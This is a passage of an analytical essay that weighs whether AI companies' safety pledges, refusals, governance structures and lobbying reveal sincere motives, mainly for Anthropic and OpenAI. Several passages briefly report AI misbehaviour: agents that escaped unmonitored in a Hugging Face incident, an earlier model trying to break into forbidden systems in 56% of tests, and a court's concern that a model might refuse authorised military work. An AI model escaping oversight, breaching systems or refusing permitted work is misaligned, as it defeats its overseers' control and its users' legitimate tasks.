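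Amodei gave his staff the same reason for the refusal as he gave the public. As with his message about Gulf money, that is only slight evidence of sincerity. The message to staff reveals more about the rivalry with OpenAI. Amodei plainly wanted Anthropic to look better than OpenAI, but a wish to beat a competitor and a fear of what that competitor might permit would have produced much the same message that week. The message also lost him some goodwill, since many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's limits.

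### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in March, and on March 26 Lin temporarily blocked both the designation and Trump's ban, as CBS News reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. On August 27 she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. According to Lin's order, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, and wrote "I think we are very close here". The email makes it hard to believe that Michael considered Anthropic a saboteur.

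A federal appeals court in Washington then upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. In the majority's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court probably would. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work.

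Neither court had to decide why Anthropic refused, but Lin's findings bear on Hegseth's accusation that it wanted "to seize veto power" over military operations, which is a charge about control, not money. Anthropic could not have exercised much of a veto. It cannot see what the military asks Claude, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has it, so the two limits were only promises in a contract. Michael did testify that Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the limits. That would have been a kind of veto, but over only two uses. A company that wanted to control the military would also have been unlikely to keep offering to help it stop using Claude.

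### What Anthropic could expect to lose

| At stake on February 26 | Extent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon | At most $100 million a year | The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days |
| Sales to the rest of the federal government | All three branches, under an August 2025 agreement | Agencies began cutting access the next day or sooner; Lin blocked the ban a month later |
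| Business with military contractors | Potentially Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's computing power | Hegseth announced a total ban; his formal letter was much narrower, and Lin ruled the total ban unlawful |

The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $9 billion by January. The Pentagon agreement was worth about 1% of that, and many insincere companies would give up 1% of their revenue for a reputation for principle.

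The threatened ban on contractors was far more serious. If Amazon and Google had obeyed it fully, Anthropic might have been unable to run Claude at all. Amodei had some reason to discount the threat, since the law Hegseth cited gave Hegseth no power over contractors' unrelated business. Hegseth's alternative, the Defense Production Act, also implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it. So Amodei could reasonably expect to lose anything from a negligible amount to the whole company.

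Some invented numbers show why that expectation matters more than the result. Suppose Amodei thought the wider ban had a 10% chance of taking hold, and would then cost $3 billion a year. Let *g* be the yearly value of the good publicity he expected from refusing. In billions of dollars, the expected cost of refusing was

$$0.1+(0.10\times 3)-g=0.4-g.$$

A purely commercial company would refuse only if it expected the publicity to be worth more than $400 million a year, or $1 billion if it thought the ban had a 30% chance of taking hold. If the ban fails in court and the publicity turns out to be worth $1 billion, someone looking back would see a $900 million profit and might conclude that the refusal had cost nothing. But Amodei couldn't have known the outcome in February.

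A refusal that later pays off is weaker evidence only to the extent that an insincere company would have seen the payoff coming. In the earlier invented example of a company turning down a lucrative contract, 30% of sincere companies refused, compared with 5% of insincere ones, or 15% if refusing also brought valuable publicity. If a fraction *f* of insincere companies would foresee the publicity, the likelihood ratio is

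$$\frac{0.30}{0.05(1-f)+0.15f}.$$

This is 6 if none of them would foresee it, 3 if half would, and 2 if all would. Amodei must have known that the issue had an audience, because he had discussed it in an essay in January and in a *New York Times* interview in February. He is less likely to have foreseen that a public attack by the president would do his company so little harm. A value near the middle of the range seems fair.

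Anthropic prospered afterwards. It told investors to expect annualised revenue of over $50 billion by the end of July, and Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. The dispute can't explain most of this growth, because revenue had already more than doubled in the six months before January and Anthropic released stronger models during the same period. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in October the company was still warning investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

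Other people bore most of the financial risk. Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. If the dispute had cut the company's value by $10 billion, he would have lost around $200 million, while he received much of the credit for standing firm. He personally risked mainly Anthropic's position at the frontier, which he had refused to risk over Gulf money. He therefore seems to have cared more about these two limits than about who profited from his company.

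### The refusal as marketing

The government was the first to call the refusal a publicity stunt. Hegseth called it "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael wrote in the memorandum justifying the designation that Anthropic was using the talks for its own "public relations". Both men were defending a decision to punish the company, but the Fudan University analysis had already made a similar argument about Anthropic's safety work, so the theory is worth taking seriously.

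The sceptics' case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance, so Amodei's refusal on surveillance is better evidence of principle. Amodei himself said Claude wasn't good enough to run autonomous weapons. A company that cared only about money might also have refused, because its sales would suffer badly if a drone killed the wrong people on Claude's instructions. Surveillance involves sorting through huge amounts of text, which Claude does well, and the public seldom learns which software a spy agency uses. Amodei did worry that Claude might collect more information than its users intended, but a company that cared only about money would have had much less reason to lose a customer over that.

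Marketing also doesn't explain the timing very well. Both limits had been in the military's usage policy from the beginning. They worked much like a test set in advance, because Anthropic chose them before it knew what the penalty would be. It also stuck to them after it was penalized. In his March 5 statement, Amodei said he was still looking for ways to work with the Pentagon that respected "our two narrow exceptions", and promised to continue supplying Claude at nominal cost for as long as the military needed it.

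The OpenAI employees who signed letters of support evidently found the stand convincing, and they had no obvious financial reason to praise a competitor. But AI developers compete fiercely for researchers, so a cynical company would also want such support. The letters are better evidence that the refusal persuaded well-informed people than that those people were right to be persuaded.

On balance, the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders cared about these two limits. It is much weaker evidence that they would stop building a model they thought was dangerous, because the limits restrict what a customer may do with Claude and did not require Anthropic to slow down.

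### The delayed release of Claude in 2022

Anthropic made an earlier sacrifice that bears more directly on speed. It had a working version of Claude in 2022 but held it back from the public until March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. In their CSET brief, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner counted the revenue Anthropic gave up as a costly signal.

When Anthropic delayed its chatbot in mid-2022, it probably thought it was giving up a modest product, because few people then expected a chatbot to become so popular. The delay looks like a larger sacrifice in hindsight because ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot with a mass audience and OpenAI has had more consumers ever since. Hindsight has the opposite effect on the Pentagon refusal, which now looks like a smaller sacrifice than it was. The CSET brief warns that signals can be "inadvertently costly", and a loss that a company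 didn't foresee is poor evidence of its motives.

Ordinary commercial motives could also explain the delay more easily than the refusal. Anthropic was a small company with little experience running a public service, and an unreliable chatbot could have embarrassed it. Nobody had threatened it or given it a deadline, and it could reverse its decision at any time. Its release of Claude after ChatGPT came out fits ordinary competition as well as it fits the "better us" argument, under which holding back makes sense only while it slows the race.

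### The founders' pledges

The pledges in Anthropic's prospectus concern the founders' own money. Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), and the shares closed at $88.91 on November 20 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). At that price, each founder's pledge is worth about $17 billion, and the seven pledges together are worth almost $120 billion.

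| | Before the gifts | After giving away 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Shares per founder | 240 million | 48 million |
| Value per founder at $88.91 | $21.3 billion | $4.3 billion |
| The seven founders' combined stake | About 10% of the company | About 2% |
| Votes the founders hold through their special share | 50.1% | 50.1% |

The last row comes from a single "Class F" share, held by the founders' joint company, that carries no right to profit. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without diluting it. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how to cast the Class F votes.

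A little algebra shows what this does to the pledge as evidence. Suppose a founder has shares worth *W* and gives away a fraction *s* of them. Let α be how much the founder cares about money, β how much he or she cares about control, and Δ*K* the control lost through the gift. The sacrifice is then

$$\alpha sW+\beta\,\Delta K.$$

With ordinary shares, every gift would also give away votes, so Δ*K* would be positive and a founder who loved control would hesitate. The Class F share makes Δ*K* zero, so the second term disappears and the pledge provides no evidence about β. A founder who cared only about control could promise to give away everything else without losing anything they valued.

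The pledge is moderate evidence that private wealth is not the founders' main motive, because all seven made it and it is larger than most such pledges. Greg Brockman had no comparable promise to point to when Musk's lawyer asked about his stake in OpenAI. But many billionaires in ordinary industries have also promised to give away at least half their wealth. Moreover, $4.3 billion is still more than anyone needs for a comfortable life, and someone who gives away $17 billion gains considerable influence over whatever it pays for. The pledge will be stronger evidence once the founders have transferred the shares.

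### Control and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Keeping control is not evidence of a lust for power either. If the founders had given away ordinary voting shares, public investors would have gained influence over Anthropic, and most of them would want higher profits. A founder who believed the "better us" argument would want to prevent this, and so would one who just enjoyed being in charge. We might be able to tell the two apart by whether they accept limits on themselves.

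The founders have accepted some limits on their control. If most of them cannot agree how to vote, the Class F share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share also disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Most importantly, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, chooses a majority of the board. The Trust has up to five trustees, and its power to choose that majority has no end date.

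The trust is a weaker check than this suggests. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can overrule it together. Anthropic's employees might refuse to go along, but OpenAI's staff helped bring Sam Altman back in 2023, and employees who own shares have a financial reason to side with a successful chief executive. Critics used to worry that large investors such as Amazon and Google could gather enough votes to change the trust's terms. Those two now hold non-voting shares, so the risk comes more from insiders than from investors.

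In its prospectus, Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants in trustees. Four of the five seats are filled, by Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They are distinguished and look hard to intimidate, but none of them is known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Trustees who depend on Anthropic's staff to explain a new model's dangers may find it hard to overrule the founders about them.

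### What a securities filing adds

All of this comes from the filing that registers the company's shares for sale, where lying is unusually risky. Under American securities law, investors can sue a company, its directors and the executives who signed such a filing over a false or misleading statement in it. That makes claims in the filing more credible than those in a mission statement.

The penalty is uneven, however, since investors often sue over a risk that a company left out but almost never because it listed too many. Anthropic devoted about 94 of roughly 300 pages to risks, and told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Once he had said so in public, any competent lawyer would have insisted on a warning, whether or not the rest of the company agreed with him,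 so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders are afraid of such risks.

Telling investors that safety will cost them money would be better evidence, because it could put them off. Anthropic did some of this in its IPO filing. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned its views on safety could also bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic also told investors that it must weigh their interests against humanity's. Axios had expected this to lower the price some of them would pay (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). But Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. If he is right, its leaders softened their message for the audience most likely to dislike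 it.

These disclosures still have a practical use. If Anthropic turns down another large customer, investors who read them before buying shares will find it hard to complain that nobody mentioned safety. The refusal will therefore carry less legal risk for Anthropic than it would for a company that had promised to maximise profits.

Legal liability gives the founders little reason to keep their pledges. Anthropic would take a legal risk by falsely stating that the founders had made them, so outsiders can be confident that they did. But if a founder changed their mind in 2030, Anthropic's 2026 statement would still have been true, and shareholders would struggle to show that they had lost anything because the founder kept the shares. Unless the pledges are binding in some other way, the founders' main reasons to keep them are conscience and reputation.

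## Safety pledges compared with what companies later did

It is too early to tell whether Anthropic's founders will give away their shares. Safety promises are easier to judge because AI developers have been making them since 2023 and have had time to keep or break several.

To check whether a company kept a pledge, an outsider needs the pledge's exact words and date, a standard for what counts as keeping it, and a record of what the company did afterward. Companies rarely set that standard, so the outsider usually has to, preferably before looking at the record. The first of three examples is a pledge about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

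| Pledge | Date | What would count as keeping it | Room for argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will give 20% of its computing power to alignment research | July 2023 | The research receives that amount by July 2027 | 20% of what? |
| Anthropic will stop training stronger models if its safeguards fall behind | September 2023 | It has the safeguards ready in time, or it stops | Anthropic defines the safeguards and can revise them |
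| OpenAI will halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards | April 2025 | Work on the model stops until the safeguards exist | Is a partial pause a halt? |

A company that breaks a safety pledge may never have meant it, or it may have changed its mind, learned something new, or found that keeping the pledge meant losing to competitors that had made none. How the company abandons the pledge helps to distinguish these explanations. A company with an honest reason has little to lose by announcing the change in advance and explaining it, while one that only wanted credit for the pledge benefits if nobody notices. It also matters whether successive changes all go in the same direction and whether they come just before the pledge would become burdensome.

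### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody had the job of monitoring them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as in the original text. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

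| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The order of the top companies means little, since one indicator separates each company from the next and the scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. The gap between the top six and the rest is more reliable. Those six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They may have scored higher because they care more about safety, or just because they employ more people to write about it.

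A low score may mean only that a company disclosed little, because just one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The study also gives a figure of 22.9%, which can't be right, because with three indicators, eleven zeros and no perfect scores, the average is at most 21%.) A company has a good reason not to disclose how it guards its weights, since the details could help thieves copy them. But Wang and colleagues point out that each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

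Other points were too easy to earn. All 16 companies got credit for reporting what their models can do, which also helps them advertise. Eight companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images although they made no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for a good step even if the company's other actions undercut it.

The scores' biggest limitation as evidence of motive is that they don't show what the companies would have done without the pledges. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report this. Without that information, a high score is evidence that a company's public conduct matches its promises, but only weak evidence that it sacrificed anything to keep them. For example, OpenAI earned the point for advancing AI safety research in a period when it closed the team to which it had made its most specific safety promise.

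### OpenAI's 20% promise

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It said it would dedicate to this "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. ("Compute" is the industry's word for computing power.)

Many people remembered this as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, but the words "secured to date" make it much smaller. Let *C* be one year's use of the computers OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and suppose, purely for illustration, that its computing power then tripled every year. Over four years it would have

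$$C+3C+9C+27C=40C.$$

| Reading of the promise | Amount for alignment | Share of four years' computing power |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's use, spread over four years | 0.2*C* | 0.5% |
| A fifth of the 2023 computers, for all four years | 0.8*C* | 2% |
| A fifth of everything | 8*C* | 20% |

The largest interpretation of the promise is 40 times the smallest, and a company that wanted outsiders to check its promise would have said which one it meant.

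OpenAI seems to have fallen short of even modest readings of its pledge. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than a year into the pledge's four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (*Fortune*, 2024) then reported that the team had never come close to receiving 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. It cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team. They were anonymous, and some were presumably disappointed, but Leike had said much the same under his own name.

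In August 2024 Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed, "as we said last july", to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. This changed the earlier pledge. It removed the limit to computers secured by 2023, which made the promise larger, but it also covered all safety work, including the routine testing and filtering that any company selling a chatbot needs. Altman presented the new promise as the old one, so he neither announced the change nor gave a reason for it.

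OpenAI may have been insincere from the start, but that isn't the most likely explanation. It made the promise partly to its own researchers, who would be the first to notice if the chips didn't arrive, so a cynical management would have done better to promise something vaguer. New information doesn't explain much either, since nothing OpenAI learned in those ten months made controlling superhuman AI look like a solved problem. Competition explains more. Chips were scarce, ChatGPT had far more users than OpenAI had planned for, and giving chips to the alignment team left fewer for the product teams. OpenAI's leaders probably planned to deliver the 20% but never let it take priority over a product, which still shows what they wanted most, at least when chips were scarce.

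### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. If a model's abilities reached a level before Anthropic had the matching safeguards, Anthropic would have to pause training or withhold the model. The promise was unusual because it didn't depend on what anyone else did. The "better us" argument gives a careful developer little reason to stop while careless ones continue, so a company that only wanted to sound careful could have left out the promise to pause or withhold.

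| Version | Date | What became looser | What became stricter or clearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Up to six months between rounds of testing, instead of three | Named the abilities that trigger each set of safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | | A new threshold for help with biological and other weapons |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | |
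| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promised to stop if others did not | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases |

By 2025 Anthropic had also dropped a promise to define each level's safeguards before training models at the level below.

The direction of these changes is informative for a simple reason. A company that expects to loosen a promise later should make a looser promise now. So if it is sincere, and revises only when it learns something, it shouldn't be able to predict which way the next revision will go. Suppose each revision by a sincere company has a 50% chance of being a loosening, and each revision by a company that wants only the appearance of safety has a 90% chance. If all four revisions were loosenings, the likelihood ratio in favour of the second kind of company would be

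$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^4\approx10.5.$$

If three were loosenings and one was a tightening, it would be

$$\frac{0.9^3\times0.1}{0.5^4}\approx1.2.$$

If version 2.1 counts as a tightening and the others as loosenings, the direction of Anthropic's revisions is hardly evidence, but this calculation treats all revisions as equally important. Dropping the promise to stop matters more than everything else in the table, and no number of risk reports would make up for it if Anthropic ever ought to stop.

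The timing of version 2.2 reflects worse on Anthropic than the narrowing of the security standard itself. Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. It is hard to believe that Anthropic just happened to discover how difficult it is to stop sophisticated insiders shortly before it had to stop them. Anthropic changed its promise to fit its conduct, but a sincere company could have done the same if it had put off the work, and changing the rule openly is better than pretending to meet it.

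Anthropic explained version 3.0 much more fully. It said that tests couldn't establish clearly enough whether a model had become dangerous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the highest levels of security alone. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, told *Time* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". According to *Time*, Anthropic would still consider delaying a model if the company was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

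The reason was competitive pressure, as Anthropic acknowledged. In 2023 it hoped other companies would copy the policy and governments would turn it into law. By 2026 several companies had published something similar, but none had made a commitment strong enough for Anthropic to feel safe stopping, and Congress had passed no such law. This was new information, but not very surprising, because competitors were already racing when Anthropic made the promise. People who joined or trusted the company because of that promise could fairly reply that a promise to stop has value only if it holds when stopping would hurt the company.

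Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the day Pete Hegseth gave its CEO, Dario Amodei, an ultimatum over military use of Claude. That week, the company kept two limits on customers' use of Claude, at great risk to itself, but dropped the main limit on its own conduct. Six weeks later it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and said the policy had not required this. Anthropic's written rules were therefore a poor predictor of both when it would loosen its limits and when it would go beyond them.

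### The critics of Anthropic and their opponents

Critics of Anthropic see the revisions as part of a longer pattern. They say that before Anthropic had a public product, Amodei gave at least two early investors the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities and would release a model only after a competitor had released one as strong. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it advertised as better than its competitors' models. Critics also point to a 2023 statement in which Anthropic promised that, until it had good evidence otherwise, it would act as if AI might prove very hard to control, and they ask what evidence would ever make it call for a halt. Their main objection is that Anthropic dropped some commitments without drawing attention to it, so employees who might have protested never had the chance.

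Their opponents reply that the critics interpret every change in the least charitable way. They argue that people running a company in a fast-moving field sometimes have to change their minds, and that acting against an earlier statement doesn't show that anyone was lying. Some of them grant that Anthropic has behaved badly in some cases, but want critics to state a standard, show that Anthropic fell below it, and say how other AI companies compare. They think "untrustworthy" is too vague a charge to test. They also complain that critics mix documented changes with guesses about what Amodei privately intended.

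The reply works better against some of the charges than others. The evidence for the early assurances is what investors remember of private conversations, and some employees have said that holding back was a strategy at the time and never a commitment, so an investor could have mistaken a plan for a promise without anyone lying. The changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, however, are in writing, and the policy supplies the standard that the critics' opponents ask for. In the first version, Anthropic promised to record any change in the document before carrying it out. Dropping a commitment without listing it among the changes would go against the spirit of that promise, even if the company had an excellent reason.

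Anthropic's intent may not matter to someone deciding whether to rely on its next promise, because an honest change of mind leaves the same gap in protection as a cynical one. The record suggests that Anthropic's promises about its own development last until they seriously threaten its place at the frontier.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. Under the version in force since April 2025, OpenAI tests its models for abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that makes existing dangers considerably worse is rated "High" and needs safeguards before release. A model that creates a new kind of danger is rated "Critical" and needs safeguards during development too. For each kind of Critical ability, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until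 it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework strengthened some commitments and weakened others. The watchdog site AI Lab Watch noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new version gave no details of OpenAI's tests, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical abilities. OpenAI made AI self-improvement a separate category but stopped tracking persuasion, arguing that it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unconvincing because OpenAI's earlier threshold had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable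 safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version. It lacks the rule about halting development, largely leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally, and replaces testing by outsiders with a statement that OpenAI "may" seek their input. It also omits some duties of the internal group that judges whether safeguards are sufficient. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the promises in the companion document, but the stronger promises OpenAI made elsewhere are not enforceable.

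Fearon's idea of tying hands would predict this from a company that wants credit for the stronger promises at little risk. But almost any company's lawyers would advise the same, even if the company fully intended to do more than the law demands. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and covers practices beyond the legal minimum.

A few weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, OpenAI found that Astra, a model not involved in the attack, might be Critical in cybersecurity.

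| 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, put its largest planned training run on hold, and said it would revise the framework |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run, which was for later versions of Astra |
| September 1 | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
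| September 3 | Released Astra |

Whether this kept the promise depends on what counts as a halt. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped some of its work on Astra while other work continued under stricter controls. The promise to "halt further development" can be read strictly, as covering all development, or more loosely, as allowing work to continue wherever OpenAI had specified good enough controls. Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI for the pause but objects that it was improvising those controls when it needed them, after promising to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI had also promised to review the framework at least once a year, and by September the text was 17 months old.

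The pause was expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research", and puts the cost of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes this as "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it, because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything its computers do. (The figure also has nothing to do with the 20% promised in 2023.)

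New information best explains the slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the agents that escaped because it had underestimated what they could do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied the changes were simply a reaction to that incident, and its discovery about Astra supports the denial. A cynical company would probably have paused too, because it had just been publicly embarrassed and a second escape could have led to lawsuits or new laws, so the two-week pause is weak evidence about motive. The hold on the largest run is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI kept it in place after resuming other work, and each week of delay helped its competitors.

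The timing is less flattering to OpenAI, which formally decided that Astra was Critical only two days before releasing it. *Path to Astra* (2026) supports the decision with tests, including one in which Astra never tried to break into forbidden systems, while an earlier model tried in 56% of cases. Those results may well justify the release. But OpenAI wanted to sell Astra and also chose the threshold, the tests and the date of the verdict, so outsiders can hardly tell whether it fitted the standard to the model.

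### Signatories in other industries

Economists have had longer to study similar pledges outside AI. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, announced that companies should serve customers, workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. More than 180 chief executives signed the statement. Raghunandan and Rajgopal, in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared the signatories with other companies in the same industries. The signatories had broken environmental and labour rules more often and paid more in penalties, and they spent more on lobbying.

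Much of this conduct came before the statement, so the study is better evidence of what kind of company signs such statements than of whether signing changes a company's behavior. The signatories were also very large, and large companies attract more inspectors. Still, if signing were a costly signal of concern for workers and the environment, the signatories should have looked better than their peers, but they looked worse.

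The AI companies seem to show the opposite pattern, since the earliest to sign the White House commitments scored highest on them. But Wang and colleagues counted what companies published about themselves, while Raghunandan and Rajgopal counted violations that regulators had found. Many of the Business Roundtable's signatories would probably have done well by the first method too, because large companies publish long reports about their good works. AI has few equivalents of a labour inspector's records, which is a reason to trust the White House scores less.

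### Pledges that depend on rivals

Anthropic gave up its promise to stop even if competitors did not, and OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its rules if a competitor did. In late 2026 both companies discussed stopping together. On November 30 OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. At Pachocki's suggestion, they proposed measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

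Kaplan replied on December 4 in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which perplexity measures badly. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

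A conditional pledge costs its maker nothing until the condition is met. Let *q* be the chance that enough competitors agree, *L* what a company would lose by slowing down, and *G* what it would gain because its competitors slow down too. The expected cost of offering the pledge is

$$q\,(L-G).$$

Suppose the leading company has *L* = 10 and *G* = 4, in billions of dollars. The offer's expected cost to the company is $300 million if it thinks there is a 5% chance of agreement, and $3 billion if it thinks the chance is 50%. For a company that is behind, *G* may be larger than *L*, in which case it would profit from a shared limit even if it didn't care about safety. An offer is therefore the strongest evidence of concern for safety when it comes from a leading company that believes others might accept.

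The offer also tests the "better us" argument more directly than any of the earlier pledges, because two of the leading companies are now publicly discussing a mutual slowdown. Their disagreement over which measure to use doesn't show that either is stalling, since Kaplan's objections are reasonable and a bad measure could make things worse. But the choice of measure also decides which company has to slow down first, so each has a commercial reason to prefer its own.

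When a company offers to join a safety agreement, actions that make agreement more likely are better evidence of its motives than the offer itself. Publishing figures that competitors can use is a small step. A larger step would be to write down, before negotiating, which developers have to join, who may inspect the measurements, and what the company will do if another developer drops out. This would make it much harder for the company to object to the conditions after its rivals had agreed.

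## Public calls for regulation compared with lobbying

A law could bind every AI developer without rivals first having to agree, so a company that says competition keeps it from being more careful should want one. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the US Senate that they want regulation, but their companies have also lobbied to weaken or stop particular laws.

Lobbying is often better evidence of motive than a speech. It costs money, and because it targets a specific text, outsiders can see which clause a company wanted to change and work out what the change would do. Much of it also happens out of public view, where a company gains less from sounding responsible. But a company that cares about safety may still think a particular bill is bad, so opposition alone shows little about its motives.

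### Why individual clauses matter

Let *w* again be the weight a company gives to harm that falls on other people. The company wants to keep a clause that costs it *C* and prevents harm *R* to others only if

$$wR>C.$$

The table applies this to an invented bill with three clauses, in millions of dollars a year.

| Clause | Cost to the company | Harm prevented | Company with *w* = 0.5 | Company with *w* = 0.05 |
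|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | 1 | 10 | Keep | Drop |
| Pay for outside audits | 4 | 10 | Keep | Drop |
| Obey a new agency's detailed standards | 15 | 5 | Drop | Drop |
| Whole bill | 20 | 25 | Oppose | Oppose |

Both companies oppose the bill, though one cares ten times as much about other people as the other does. Only the amendments they request reveal this difference. Like decisions to release a model, these requests also depend on what a company believes, since one that honestly thinks audits are useless will ask to drop them even if it cares about the public. Still, it helps to ask whether each request would save the company money, make the public safer, or both.

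### Altman's testimony and the EU AI Act

According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023 that if he could write the rules, he would create an agency to license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", require models to pass tests for dangerous abilities before release, and require independent audits. His written testimony was softer. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements", and registration alone would not require a company to get permission.

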